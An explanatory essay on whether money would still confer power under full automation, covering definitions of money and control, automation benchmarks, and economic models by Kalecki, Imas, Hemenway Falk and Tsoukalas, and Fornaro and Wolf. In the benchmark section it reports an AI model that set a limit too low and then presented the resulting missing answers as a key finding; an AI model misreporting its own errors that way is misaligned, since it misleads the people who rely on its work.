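# Does money still track power once production no longer needs human labor or consumers?

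## What do money and power mean here, and what connects them today?

In present-day economies, people and firms with money get most things done by paying other people to work, sell, campaign or stand guard. Full automation means that machines can do every productive task, including building and repairing machines, at least as cheaply as people. The machines' legal owners, whether individuals, firms or states, would then no longer have to hire anyone. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would follow. Owners might still need customers, markets and a currency. Alternatively, direct control of energy, weapons and compute (the chips and data centers that run AI) might matter more than money. No economy has reached full automation, so claims about one are either implications of a model or conjecture, and the relevant observations come from other cases, such as states that depend on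 oil revenue.

### Money, capital and control

Economists commonly define money by its uses. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), lists three. Money is a store of value, which people expect to keep its worth over time; a unit of account, in which shops and contracts state prices; and a medium of exchange, or means of payment, which people accept because they plan to swap it for something else. Cigarettes were a medium of exchange in some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, where even non-smokers took them in trade.

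The three uses usually go together, and Banco de España's *What is money?* counts as money only what serves all three at once. But something can serve one use without serving the others. A house stores value well but is impractical for paying a bill. In the five years after the First World War, German prices in marks doubled 38 times, and some Germans turned to foreign currencies to buy and sell. The uses could also separate under full automation, where owners might keep quoting prices to one another long after they stopped keeping their savings in any currency.

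Modern money is also a claim on somebody. A bank deposit is the bank's IOU to the depositor, and a banknote is the central bank's IOU to whoever holds it. McLeay and colleagues point out that if everyone in an economy pooled their assets and debts, all financial claims, including money, would cancel out, leaving only things like machinery, land, houses and gold. Doubling everyone's bank balance would not add any machines. A balance gives its holder a say over who uses the machines only while other people honor it. The Bank of England's *Why does money depend on trust?* similarly describes money as an IOU that everyone accepts.

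Capital means produced things used in production, such as factories, chips and robots. In everyday speech the word also covers the money that could buy those things, which causes some confusion in this debate. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, uses it for everything productive besides labor, down to the chair and scissors in a barber shop. That wider sense includes land and mineral deposits, which nobody produced. The narrower sense is more useful here because robots could build more robots but not more land.

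Control is different from ownership. A company can hold the title to a data center, and pension funds may hold shares in the company, but technicians have the passwords, guards control the gate, and a utility can cut the power. These people normally respect the company's title, so nobody notices the difference between owning the data center and controlling it. If the guards locked the company out, it would still have the title, and perhaps a billion dollars in the bank, but it could not run any programs there until a court or somebody with more guards stepped in.

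Power, finally, means the ability to get results even when others resist, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. A rich person who buys dinner from a willing cook has purchasing power, but we learn little from the purchase about what would happen if the cook, a rival, or the government objected. Power in this sense also depends on how much power other people have. If every owner's stock of machines doubled overnight, they would all be richer, but none would gain an advantage over the others.

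### How money becomes power

Much of the money that changes hands pays for labor. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, puts wages at about 60 percent of all income. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the work people do.) Most of the rest is the capital share, the income that goes to owners of capital. An employer who wants a bridge, a newspaper or a private army has to offer terms that enough people will accept, and those people can quit or strike. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, though at greater risk to themselves, and a ruler whose troops will not fire risks losing power no matter how much money the ruler has.

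Full automation would close this channel. An owner would buy or build a machine instead of offering someone a job, and the machine would have no other job to go to. (Whether it would do what the owner wanted is a question about control.) Soldiering is not production in the usual sense, but machines that could do every job in a factory and a repair shop could presumably do much of a soldier's work too, though this is conjecture and a lot depends on it.

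Buying goods also depends on people who could refuse, both the sellers and the workers who make the goods. Sellers rarely turn money down because they expect other people to accept it in turn. Under full automation, sellers would no longer need the workers, but the owner of a mine or a chip plant could still decline to sell, or ask for something other than currency. Governments already block some sales, such as arms exports, whatever the price offered. Buyers would therefore still depend on people who could refuse, but those people would be other owners, and there might be very few of them.

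In politics, donors pay for campaigns, lobbyists and media, but they too have to persuade people. A voter can watch an advertisement and still vote the other way, and even a bribe needs an official willing to take it. People could still vote under full automation, since voting doesn't require a job. But an election result takes effect because officials, police and soldiers carry it out. If machines did those jobs, whether the result took effect would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

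Taxation turns private money into state power by funding judges, soldiers, teachers and roads. Taxpayers can hide income, move abroad or rebel, and tax officials can look away, so governments have needed some cooperation from the people they tax. Much of today's revenue comes from wages, which full automation would eliminate. A state would then have to tax the machines' owners or own the machines itself. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for sharing the gains if the capital share rises greatly, but expressly sets aside how the state would raise the revenue. That is sensible for comparing proposals, but it leaves out the hardest part of the power question. Taxing a few owners who command their own machines may be more like negotiating with them than like the routine withholding of tax from everyone's wages.

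### How near full automation is

A machine that can do a job but costs ten times the human wage does not meet the definition, and neither does a fleet of robots that needs human mechanics to keep it running. Because the definition is about ability and cost, people could still work after it is met, either because they like to or because some customers prefer a human. In late 2026, AI was still far from meeting the definition, though it was getting closer quickly in some kinds of work.

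For work done at a computer, one of the better measures is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional produced, and count the project as automated if the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that within a year of the index's release, the share of projects automated by the best system rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent. The higher score was achieved by Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which has since released newer ones. How long a project takes a person does not predict whether AI will fail at it. Current models finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a professional hours, but they still cannot transcribe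 music. The average can therefore rise quickly while AI still fails at a few kinds of work, which matters for a definition that says "every" task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

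Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to testing a whole job. They graded six leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards the staff apply to colleagues. The best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying. Epoch has, however, partly automated making basic charts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models, and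 none of the six met the standard for employees.

Automating physical work is further off, mainly because of cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. General repair is among the jobs where present-day robots can do little even in highly controlled environments, which counts against any forecast of machines that maintain themselves.

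*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, reports a much faster trend. It compares the leading system at each date with the best system of October 2024. The leader's odds of outscoring that older system doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On one test with real robots, the top language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Another year at the recent pace would raise the completion rate to about nine in ten, at around $12 per success. A year at the slower pace would raise it to about one in four.

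Three months of data is weak evidence of a trend. But the two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because the $115 covers running the AI model but not the cost of the robot. Control software could become cheap years before robot bodies do. Anthropic's 40-year forecast depends on robot prices continuing to fall at their past rate, which would change if robots began building robots.

There are also reasons to distrust confident dates. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) collects decades of forecasts about general-purpose robots, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 remark that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. The paper also reports experiments that put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well when the same situations were presented as text, but in the simulation they often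 misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experiments were meant to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence about real homes, but a robot that makes such mistakes in a kitchen is still some way from running a factory unattended.

### Three questions and four views

The question of whether money would still track power under full automation combines three questions that can have different answers: whether owners need mass customers, whether they need markets and a currency, and whether they need other people to respect their property rights.

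Suppose one owner has the mines and another has the chip plants. Neither needs mass customers, because neither sells to the public, but they have to trade with each other and would probably want some way to keep accounts. Now suppose a single owner has the mines, the plants, the power stations and the robots. That owner resembles Robinson Crusoe, McLeay and colleagues' example of a man who doesn't need money because he eats the berries he gathers. Unlike Crusoe, though, this owner would have neighbors, who might seize the mines. Keeping them would depend on whether the neighbors respected the owner's title or the owner could hold the mines by force. Owners can lose their claim to property even when the property itself survives. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the French Revolution, when revolutionaries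 took nobles' property by violence. It also describes a quieter, hypothetical route, in which some owners make the law so complex that others lose their property by due process.

There are four competing views of what would happen if production no longer needed human labor. The first is that demand would collapse, because people without wages could not buy what the machines made. The second is that capital would matter more than ever, because it could do the work that owners now have to hire people for. The third, forecast by Elon Musk, is that money would become irrelevant. The fourth is that force would decide who held power, because whoever commanded the armed machines could take everything else.

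These views conflict less than they seem to. Demand from households could collapse while owners went on building for themselves and each other. Money could lose its uses while capital gained in importance, because a claim on a robot is different from the robot itself. But the view that capital would matter more than ever assumes that the machines' legal owners would also control them, which the view about force denies.

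## Can production carry on without mass consumers?

The view that demand would collapse begins with a sound observation. Somebody has to buy what the machines make, and people without wages cannot buy much. Suppose, then, that automation is complete and that nobody outside a small group of owners has any income. Economists divide the output of a closed economy, one without foreign trade, by use:

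output = consumption + investment + government spending

Investment here means new machines, buildings and software. Buying shares does not count, because it only transfers existing property from one person to another. The equation applies to the world because the world is a closed economy, but a single country needs an extra term for trade. The equation does not depend on how many people consume. Yachts bought by a few thousand owners count as consumption, just as groceries bought by a hundred million households do. When a mining company buys robots, that counts as investment whether or not the ore is ever used to make consumer goods.

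The equation is true by definition, so it proves less than this may suggest. Statisticians count goods that a firm has made but cannot sell as investment in inventories, so the two sides match even in a slump. An economy without mass consumers is possible in accounting terms, but whether owners would spend enough to keep the machines busy depends on their behavior. Economists have argued about that since the early nineteenth century.

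### An economy of machines and owners

Suppose machines worth 200 produce goods worth 100 a year without any labor. Machines worth 20 wear out each year and are replaced from that output. The owners consume 10 and add the remaining 70 to their stock of machines, which grows 35 percent, from 200 to 270. Investment of 90 (20 in replacements and 70 in additions) and consumption of 10 account for the whole 100, so no goods remain unsold even though only the owners have bought anything.

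If the owners keep dividing output in the same way, the stock of machines, output and the owners' consumption all grow by 35 percent a year, and each is about twenty times as large after ten years. Owners who consumed nothing could raise the growth rate to 40 percent. If they consumed 80, growth would stop, because the remaining 20 would only make up for wear. Consumption by other people would slow growth in the same way, since a machine making shirts for the public cannot make another machine at the same time.

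The example is simplified, and its numbers are invented. It treats machines and consumer goods as interchangeable and ignores land, ore and energy, any of which could limit growth. It also assumes that owners want to invest whatever they do not consume, and most of the older dispute was about that assumption.

### The dispute over machines that make machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, described an economy much like this one in works published from 1894 on. He started from Karl Marx's tables of trade between two departments of production, one making means of production (such as machines and raw materials) and the other making consumer goods. In passages that Rosa Luxemburg quotes at length in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Tugan-Baranovsky argued that production creates its own market as long as the departments grow in the right proportions. Total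 demand could then rise even while people consumed less. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker stops buying bread, but somebody has to build the machine and supply it with fuel and lubricants. He thought crises happened because producers got the proportions wrong, not because workers were poor.

Tugan-Baranovsky took the argument to its limit in a passage about an almost fully automated economy. The Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin (1925) reprinted it in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* to ridicule it. In it, machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps the whole apparatus running, and the factories still sell everything they make. If the owners decide to consume less, more coal and iron go into producing coal and iron, until the deposits run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like nonsense but insisted that it was true. His critics regarded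 the case as a fantasy, but it matters here because full automation would remove even the last worker.

Luxemburg objected that he had shown only that his arithmetic was consistent. In a table, goods pass smoothly between departments because the person who draws it up makes them, so growth can continue indefinitely on paper. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the machine economy above, which sells all its output because the example assumes that the owners invest 90.

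Luxemburg's own theory, which the economist Riccardo Bellofiore summarizes in *Re-reading Luxemburg*, went further. She held that owners as a whole could not find buyers for the goods that make up their reinvested profits. Workers can spend only their wages, owners by definition do not consume the profit they reinvest, and everyone else lives on income that comes from workers or owners. She concluded that capitalism needs buyers from outside it, such as peasants and colonies, and would break down once it had absorbed them all.

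In the example, Luxemburg's question is who buys the 70 of new machines. Bukharin replied that other owners buy them to expand their plants, which shows that outside buyers are not strictly necessary. Bellofiore thinks Luxemburg's critics missed her better point, which was about incentives. Owners will buy the 70 only if they expect somebody to want what the new machines produce next year and the year after.

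Karl Kautsky, a leading theorist of German socialism whom Luxemburg also quotes, thought that Tugan-Baranovsky had fallen for an illusion. Hundreds of firms may help make one shirt, including those that make the rails and steam engines used to bring the cotton to port. An old industrial country that specializes in rails and engines can seem to produce for the sake of producing, because the people who wear the shirts live elsewhere. Kautsky added that Tugan-Baranovsky's most startling results hold only for the moment when a stationary economy begins to grow. In the example, if owners suddenly cut their consumption from 80 to 10, growth of 35 percent a year would bring it back above 80 after seven years. Production and consumption would then grow together, as Kautsky expected, but all the consumers would be owners.

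Bukharin had three further objections. The first was that producing more fuel takes more miners, who buy bread, but full automation removes the need for miners. The second was that if the coal and iron go into textile mills and breweries, these will produce far more cloth and beer than the owners can use. That surplus appears only if owners choose to build such plants, and machines that can build a mill could build a data center or a rocket instead. The third was that if the coal and iron are used only to produce more coal and iron, the work serves no human want and is pointless. This objection is harder to dismiss because production does have to serve some want in the end, although a want shared by very few people would be enough.

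The Polish economist Michał Kalecki gave the most balanced judgment in a 1967 essay (Kalecki 1971), which found serious mistakes in both Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg, and something right in each. Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what may happen with what does happen. Owners can always buy up the whole output by investing enough, but he never explained why they would keep doing it. Kalecki imagined an economy in which capital grows by 4 percent a year and 3 percent of it wears out, so owners have to invest 7 percent of their capital. They do so readily because sales have always kept up. If for some reason they become willing to invest only 6 percent, investment falls by about 14 percent relative to capital. Profits and employment fall too, and then the owners do not want to invest even 6 percent. Nothing in the economy pulls it back to the old path. Kalecki thought that new technology mainly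 kept growth going in practice, since it gives people who invest today an advantage over those who invested yesterday.

Kalecki did not think that making machines for the sake of machines was impossible, or even odd under capitalism. Owners produce for profit, so producing coal and steel is as justified as producing bread if it is profitable. Luxemburg had written as though all owners decided on investment together and were deterred by the lack of a final buyer. Kalecki replied that capitalists "do not invest as a class", but that if they did, they might invest just as Tugan-Baranovsky had prescribed.

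That remark has more force under full automation than it had in 1967. Tugan-Baranovsky himself said that planners with full information and the power to move resources could match supply to demand however little people consumed. A single private owner of all the mines, chip plants and robots, or a state that owned them, would be close to being such a planner and could order more machines without first considering who would buy the output. A thousand competing owners would still have to guess each other's plans, and they could all lose confidence at once. So the more concentrated ownership became, the less production would depend on expectations about customers.

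### Where owners' profits come from

Kalecki's theory of profits makes the same point in a more exact form. All income is either wages or profits. All spending, if the government and foreign trade are left aside, is workers' consumption, owners' consumption or investment. Total income equals total spending, and if workers spend everything they earn, their wages cancel out against their consumption. This leaves:

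profits = owners' consumption + investment

The result holds as long as workers save nothing and the government's budget and foreign trade are both balanced. Profits here are gross, so they include the money needed to replace worn equipment. The general version in Kalecki's *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy 1933-70* adds the budget deficit and the export surplus, subtracts workers' savings, and counts profits after tax. The machine economy has no wages, so profits are 10 plus 90, the entire output.

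Kalecki held that owners' spending causes their profits. When one owner spends money on a machine or a dinner, another owner receives it, so owners as a group earn as much as they consume and invest. If they all stopped spending, they would earn nothing. Under these assumptions, even in an economy full of workers, workers' purchases add nothing to owners' total profits, because they only return the wages that owners have paid.

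Workers' spending affects how much the economy produces. Kalecki assumed that firms' pricing fixes the share of profits in income. If that share is 40 percent, which is roughly right today, every dollar of profit comes with $1.50 of wages, so a one-dollar cut in investment lowers total income by at least $2.50. Without wages, it would lower income by one dollar, plus a little more as owners consumed less. A loss of confidence among investors would therefore spread less in a machine economy. But investment there is 90 percent of output in the example, so it could fall much further.

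A firm can fail for lack of customers even if owners as a group can carry on without mass consumers. A toothbrush maker cannot support itself through its own investment spending, so if all its customers lived on wages and those wages disappeared, it would have to retool or close. But the owners of a steel mill and a chip plant could still sell to each other, and somebody who owned all three businesses could convert the toothbrush factory to make something else. People who ask who will buy the products if nobody has a job mistake a need of each seller for a need of owners as a group. Kalecki warned against similar reasoning from one firm to all firms. He pointed out that a firm that cuts its own workers' wages can expand, but when every firm does the same, falling prices soon wipe out most of the gain.

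### Customers paid from taxes on owners

Owners might still seem to have a selfish reason to give the public an income, since the public would spend it on their products. Suppose the machine economy is running at full capacity, and the state taxes the owners 30 a year and gives the money to everyone else, who spend all of it.

| Use of the year's output of 100 | No tax | Tax of 30, paid to the public |
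|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn machines | 20 | 20 |
| Owners' consumption | 10 | 10 |
| Other people's consumption | 0 | 30 |
| Additional machines | 70 | 40 |
| Growth of the stock of machines | 35% | 20% |

The owners pay 30 in tax and get it back when people spend it on their goods, so their sales are still 100. But they give up goods worth 30 that they would otherwise have turned into machines. If they drew on savings to buy as many machines as before, prices would rise until somebody bought less, because the machines cannot make more than 100. In a real economy the change would also take time, since a plant that makes machine tools cannot quickly switch to bread. Kalecki noted that when factories are fully used, even subsidies on workers' goods lower prices only in the longer run, by encouraging investment in the industries that make those goods.

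Some owners would gain from a basic income. A company with food plants would pay only its share of the tax but could win a large share of the new sales, while makers of machine tools would pay the tax and lose orders. Consumer-goods firms might well lobby for a basic income because it would serve their own interests, though it would not serve the interests of owners as a group.

The result depends on the economy running at full capacity. In a 1937 essay, Kalecki assumed spare workers and equipment and found that taxing owners to pay the unemployed raises gross profits by the amount of the tax, leaving owners no worse off. Owners might also pay for other reasons, such as sympathy or fear of unrest.

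### Who buys the output today

People who argue that the American economy is already starting to do without ordinary consumers sometimes cite the richest tenth's share of consumer spending. The research firm Moody's Analytics put that share at 45.8 percent for 2025. Its earlier estimate was 49.2 percent, before it changed how it accounts for taxes (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The government's survey of household spending gives a much lower figure, 22.9 percent in 2024, which was slightly lower than a decade before. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) also cites an experimental official series that adjusts the survey to match the national accounts. That series puts the share at 25.7 percent in 2023, compared with 26.3 percent in 2000.

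The gap is so wide because Moody's infers spending from saving. It estimates how much each income group saves, mostly from wealth data, and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. The survey asks people what they spent, but its total is less than 60 percent of consumer spending in the national accounts, and the richest people are the least willing to answer. The economist Antoine Levy has pointed out that the top tenth receives roughly 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers. Since people with high incomes also save more of their income, their share of spending has to be lower than that. If Levy is right, the true figure is probably between a quarter and a third. Even Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimates, is more confident that the share has risen than he is about its level.

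Even a higher number would not settle much, because the richest tenth is more than ten million households, many of them living on the salaries of doctors, lawyers and managers. Full automation would eliminate those salaries too, and the remaining owners could be a far smaller group.

Investment in AI looks a little like Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron, with companies buying machines from each other on a vast scale. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent, with investment, consumer spending and government spending all contributing. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent and consumer spending at 3.8 percent, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third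 quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI. He also thinks that rising share prices drove the growth in consumption, in which case a crash in AI stocks would reduce both investment and consumption.

AI's share of growth depends on what one counts. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported an estimate of about a third. In November, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) attributed that figure to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. But much of the equipment is imported, and imports subtract from a country's GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, imports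 of computers and chips took away about as much growth as investment in computers and software added. This correction matters less for the question of who buys than for American growth, because somebody paid for the machines wherever they were built.

These figures show that investment can provide a lot of demand for a while, which neither Luxemburg nor Kalecki would have denied, but not that it can do so without the public as eventual customers. AI companies are building data centers because they expect to sell services to businesses and individuals, most of whom earn wages or sell to people who do. Also, spending that starts small and rises very fast can account for a third of a year's growth while consumers still buy most of what the economy produces.

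### What the growth would be for

If the public no longer bought anything, the chain would have to end in something that owners wanted. Their personal comfort probably would not be enough, because it has a natural limit that some other wants do not. In the example, owners' consumption is twenty times higher after ten years, and even an extravagant person would probably have little use for twenty times as many houses.

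Security is the clearest case. Suppose two owners start with equal stocks of machines, and one stops expanding while the other keeps growing at 35 percent a year. After ten years the second has twenty times as many, and if some of them are weapons, the first has reason to be afraid, so neither can safely stop unless both do. Kalecki believed that arms orders already had a leading role in keeping up demand in the American economy of the 1960s, and he found this even more absurd than machines that make machines. He counted only arms the government paid for by borrowing or by taxing profits, because a tax on workers just replaces their spending with the state's. With no wages left to tax, all military spending would count.

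Status can work in a similar way, since having the largest space station confers status only until a rival builds a larger one. Other projects could absorb almost any amount of output, such as settling other planets or running ever larger computations to find ways to prolong the owners' lives. It is conjecture that owners would want these things. But Bukharin's objection would not apply to an economy that grew for such purposes, because it would be serving human wants, though only those of a few people.

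Some owners might instead decide that they had enough. Growth would then stop, but they still would not need mass customers. Owners who were content with 10 a year could get it from machines worth 25, which would produce 12.5 and use 2.5 of that to replace wear. The other 175 could stand idle, and the owners would still have everything they wanted. Letting the public use the idle machines would be cheap, since the main expense would be extra wear, but owners who refused would not lose any sales they needed.

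## Could lost wages stall the economy before automation is complete?

No economy will reach full automation in one step. Owners whose machines did everything would not need the public as customers, but for years, perhaps decades, machines would take over a growing share of the work while most firms still sold to people who live on wages. If those wages fell quickly enough, firms might lose so many sales that they stopped investing, and the economy could get stuck partway to full automation. Wages also help pay for new machines, because workers save and invest some of what they earn, often through pension funds.

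### When the customers are the workers

Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, gives the popular version of the worry about sales. He writes that he often asks people in AI who will buy their products after AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and that they have no answer. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, made the same argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel*. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas quotes Ford's prediction that an economy driven by mass-market production "must ultimately go into decline" once automation has gone far enough. Ford reasoned that the people who depend on jobs for their income are the same people who buy the products.

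Production for owners could grow while mass-market production declined, so Ford's claim alone does not imply that total output will fall. To predict that fall, one also has to explain why owners would not spend or invest what workers used to earn.

Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishermen, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so most of the machines' capacity of 10,000 goes unused.

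Most economists who forecast growth from AI leave this possibility out. They often start from Hulten's theorem, which implies that if the labor in some industry costs 10 percent of GDP and AI makes it free, GDP rises by about 10 percent. That works if the economy keeps using everything it can produce. It kept doing so when machines replaced telephone operators, because there was other work for the operators to do. Imas asks whether it would still do so if AI took over many industries at once.

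### How output could fall by half

Imas's model depends on the propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. Workers spend 90 cents and owners 20 cents. People also buy a certain amount regardless of their current income, which he calls baseline consumption. Every purchase is income for somebody, who spends part of it, which is income for somebody else, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives:

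output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

At the start, labor's share of income is 0.60, so the average propensity to consume is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts labor's share to 0.05, which lowers the average propensity to 0.235. It also lowers prices by 30 percent, but this raises baseline consumption only to 40. Output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could make far more than before, because firms produce only what they can sell.

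Baseline consumption rises so little because of satiation, the idea that people eventually have enough of a product however cheap it gets. Imas borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay replied that use per person rose around 13,000-fold. If that is right, lighting is a poor example of satiation. The result depends heavily on satiation. If baseline consumption had doubled to about 77, output would have stayed at 100 even with almost no wages. It would also have stayed at 100 if owners had spent 58 cents of each extra dollar.

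The model's other big assumption is that nobody invests, so money that owners do not spend drops out of it. This lets Imas isolate the effect of moving income from workers to owners. In practice, extra saving usually lowers interest rates, and firms borrow to build things that were not worth building before. But rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. If firms would need a rate well below zero to invest everything owners wanted to save, incomes would fall until owners had less to save.

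In Imas's second example, which adds investment, firms begin by investing 15 percent of output. After wages collapse, they would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100. They don't, and output falls to about 37. The formula gives that figure if investment stays at 15 percent of the shrinking output and cheaper goods do not raise baseline consumption at all, so it is a pessimistic case. Tugan-Baranovsky's owners would readily have invested half of output, but they were making machines for each other. Partway through automation, many firms would still be making groceries and sofas for wage earners and would have little reason to expand while their customers were getting poorer.

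Imas himself thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects a gradual transition, in which people keep the jobs that need physical presence, trust or a legally responsible human. He also expects owners to find new things to want, as earlier generations did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and to invest in supplying them. He thinks governments would expand social insurance or set up a public investment fund before output started to fall. But he thinks weak demand could hold growth to the lower end of current forecasts.

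Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Imas argues that the labor share would have to fall a long way before output did, but that is true only if lower prices raise baseline consumption a lot. With his own figure of 40, output falls as soon as the labor share drops below 57 percent, which would not be a large fall. A gradual transition therefore would not prevent the slump by itself, but it would give owners time to find new wants and governments time to act. New wants and investment are better reasons to doubt that a slump would happen, because the model produces one only when owners run out of wants and leave their savings idle.

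### Why firms would not stop themselves

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms would not slow their layoffs even if they could see that the layoffs were losing them customers. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. For each task, a firm can pay a worker a wage w or pay c to have AI do it, so automating a task saves s = w − c.

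Automation also costs the firms some sales. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs make up a share η of the lost wage from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms split the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving s but loses only ℓ/N. Its rivals lose the rest. What eventually stops it is that each further task is harder to hand over to AI. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs kα to integrate, where k is a constant. The firm carries on until that cost uses up its private gain:

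kα = s − ℓ/N

If the firms decided together to maximize their combined profits, they would count the whole of the lost sales and stop at kα = s − ℓ. The difference between the two automation rates is

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The gap is zero with a single firm, because a monopolist bears the whole loss, and it widens as the number of competitors grows. Foresight does not narrow the gap, because a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. If they automate, it loses sales anyway and might as well save on wages. Better AI widens the gap further, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others by producing more, but none of them gains any when they all do it.

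In the paper's illustrative case, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages, and there are very many firms. Then s is 70 percent of the wage and ℓ is 35 percent, so firms automate at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. The table gives the calculation for k equal to the wage.

| Per 100 of original wages | Firms decide together | Many firms decide separately |
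|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 70% |
| Wages saved, less payments for AI | 24.5 | 49.0 |
| Cost of integrating AI | 6.1 | 24.5 |
| Lost sales | 12.3 | 24.5 |
| Change in profits | +6.1 | 0 |
| Workers' lost income | 24.5 | 49.0 |

Competing firms end up with the same profits they had before AI arrived, and their workers lose twice as much income as they would if the firms cooperated.

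The model first assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, an assumption Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax. If integrating AI cost nothing, owners who spent at least ℓ/s of their profits in the industry would replace the lost sales. That threshold is half in the illustrative case, the same share that workers spend of their wages. With integration costs, owners' spending narrows the gap between actual automation and the joint optimum but does not close it. With seven firms instead of very many, firms automate 65 percent of tasks if owners spend nothing in the industry and 61 percent if owners spend half their profits there, compared with a joint optimum of 35 percent. The effect is small because each firm keeps automating until the last task adds almost no profit for its owner to spend, even though automating that task still eliminates a worker's wage.

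The result therefore holds despite the obvious objection, but two other features of the basic model limit what it shows about a stalled economy. First, output never falls. Every firm sells as much as before at a lower price, so the trap lowers profits and wages but not production. Second, the model covers a single industry, and money that leaves the industry does not come back. According to the paper, this understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But profits and payments for AI also spread across industries. An owner who buys none of this industry's products may still buy a yacht or a data center. For the economy as a whole, it therefore matters again whether owners spend or invest what workers have lost, which is the question Imas's model ended on.

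Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that taxing each automated task by the amount of sales its automation takes from the firm's rivals would remove the gap. In their illustrative case, the tax would be about 35 percent of the wage. A basic income would leave people better off but would not change the automation rate, because it does not affect what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits would not change the rate either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their model describes. Falling profits during a wave of layoffs would be a sign of the effect, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

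### What a central bank could do

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, models the whole economy, including investment. In the model, workers spend all their wages, while capitalists own the machines, value wealth for its own sake and save much of their income. In the first scenario, the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate at its pre-AI level. The total of capitalists' consumption and investment then stays the same, so by Kalecki's profit equation, profits cannot change either.

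That forces output down. Suppose profits are 40 out of an output of 100, and automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent, as in Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example. If profits are still 40, output has to be 93, because 40 is 43 percent of 93. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53. Meanwhile, the economy's capacity could have grown by 10 percent. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. Each firm automates to cut its costs and raise its sales, but when they all do, sales may fall even for the firms that automated.

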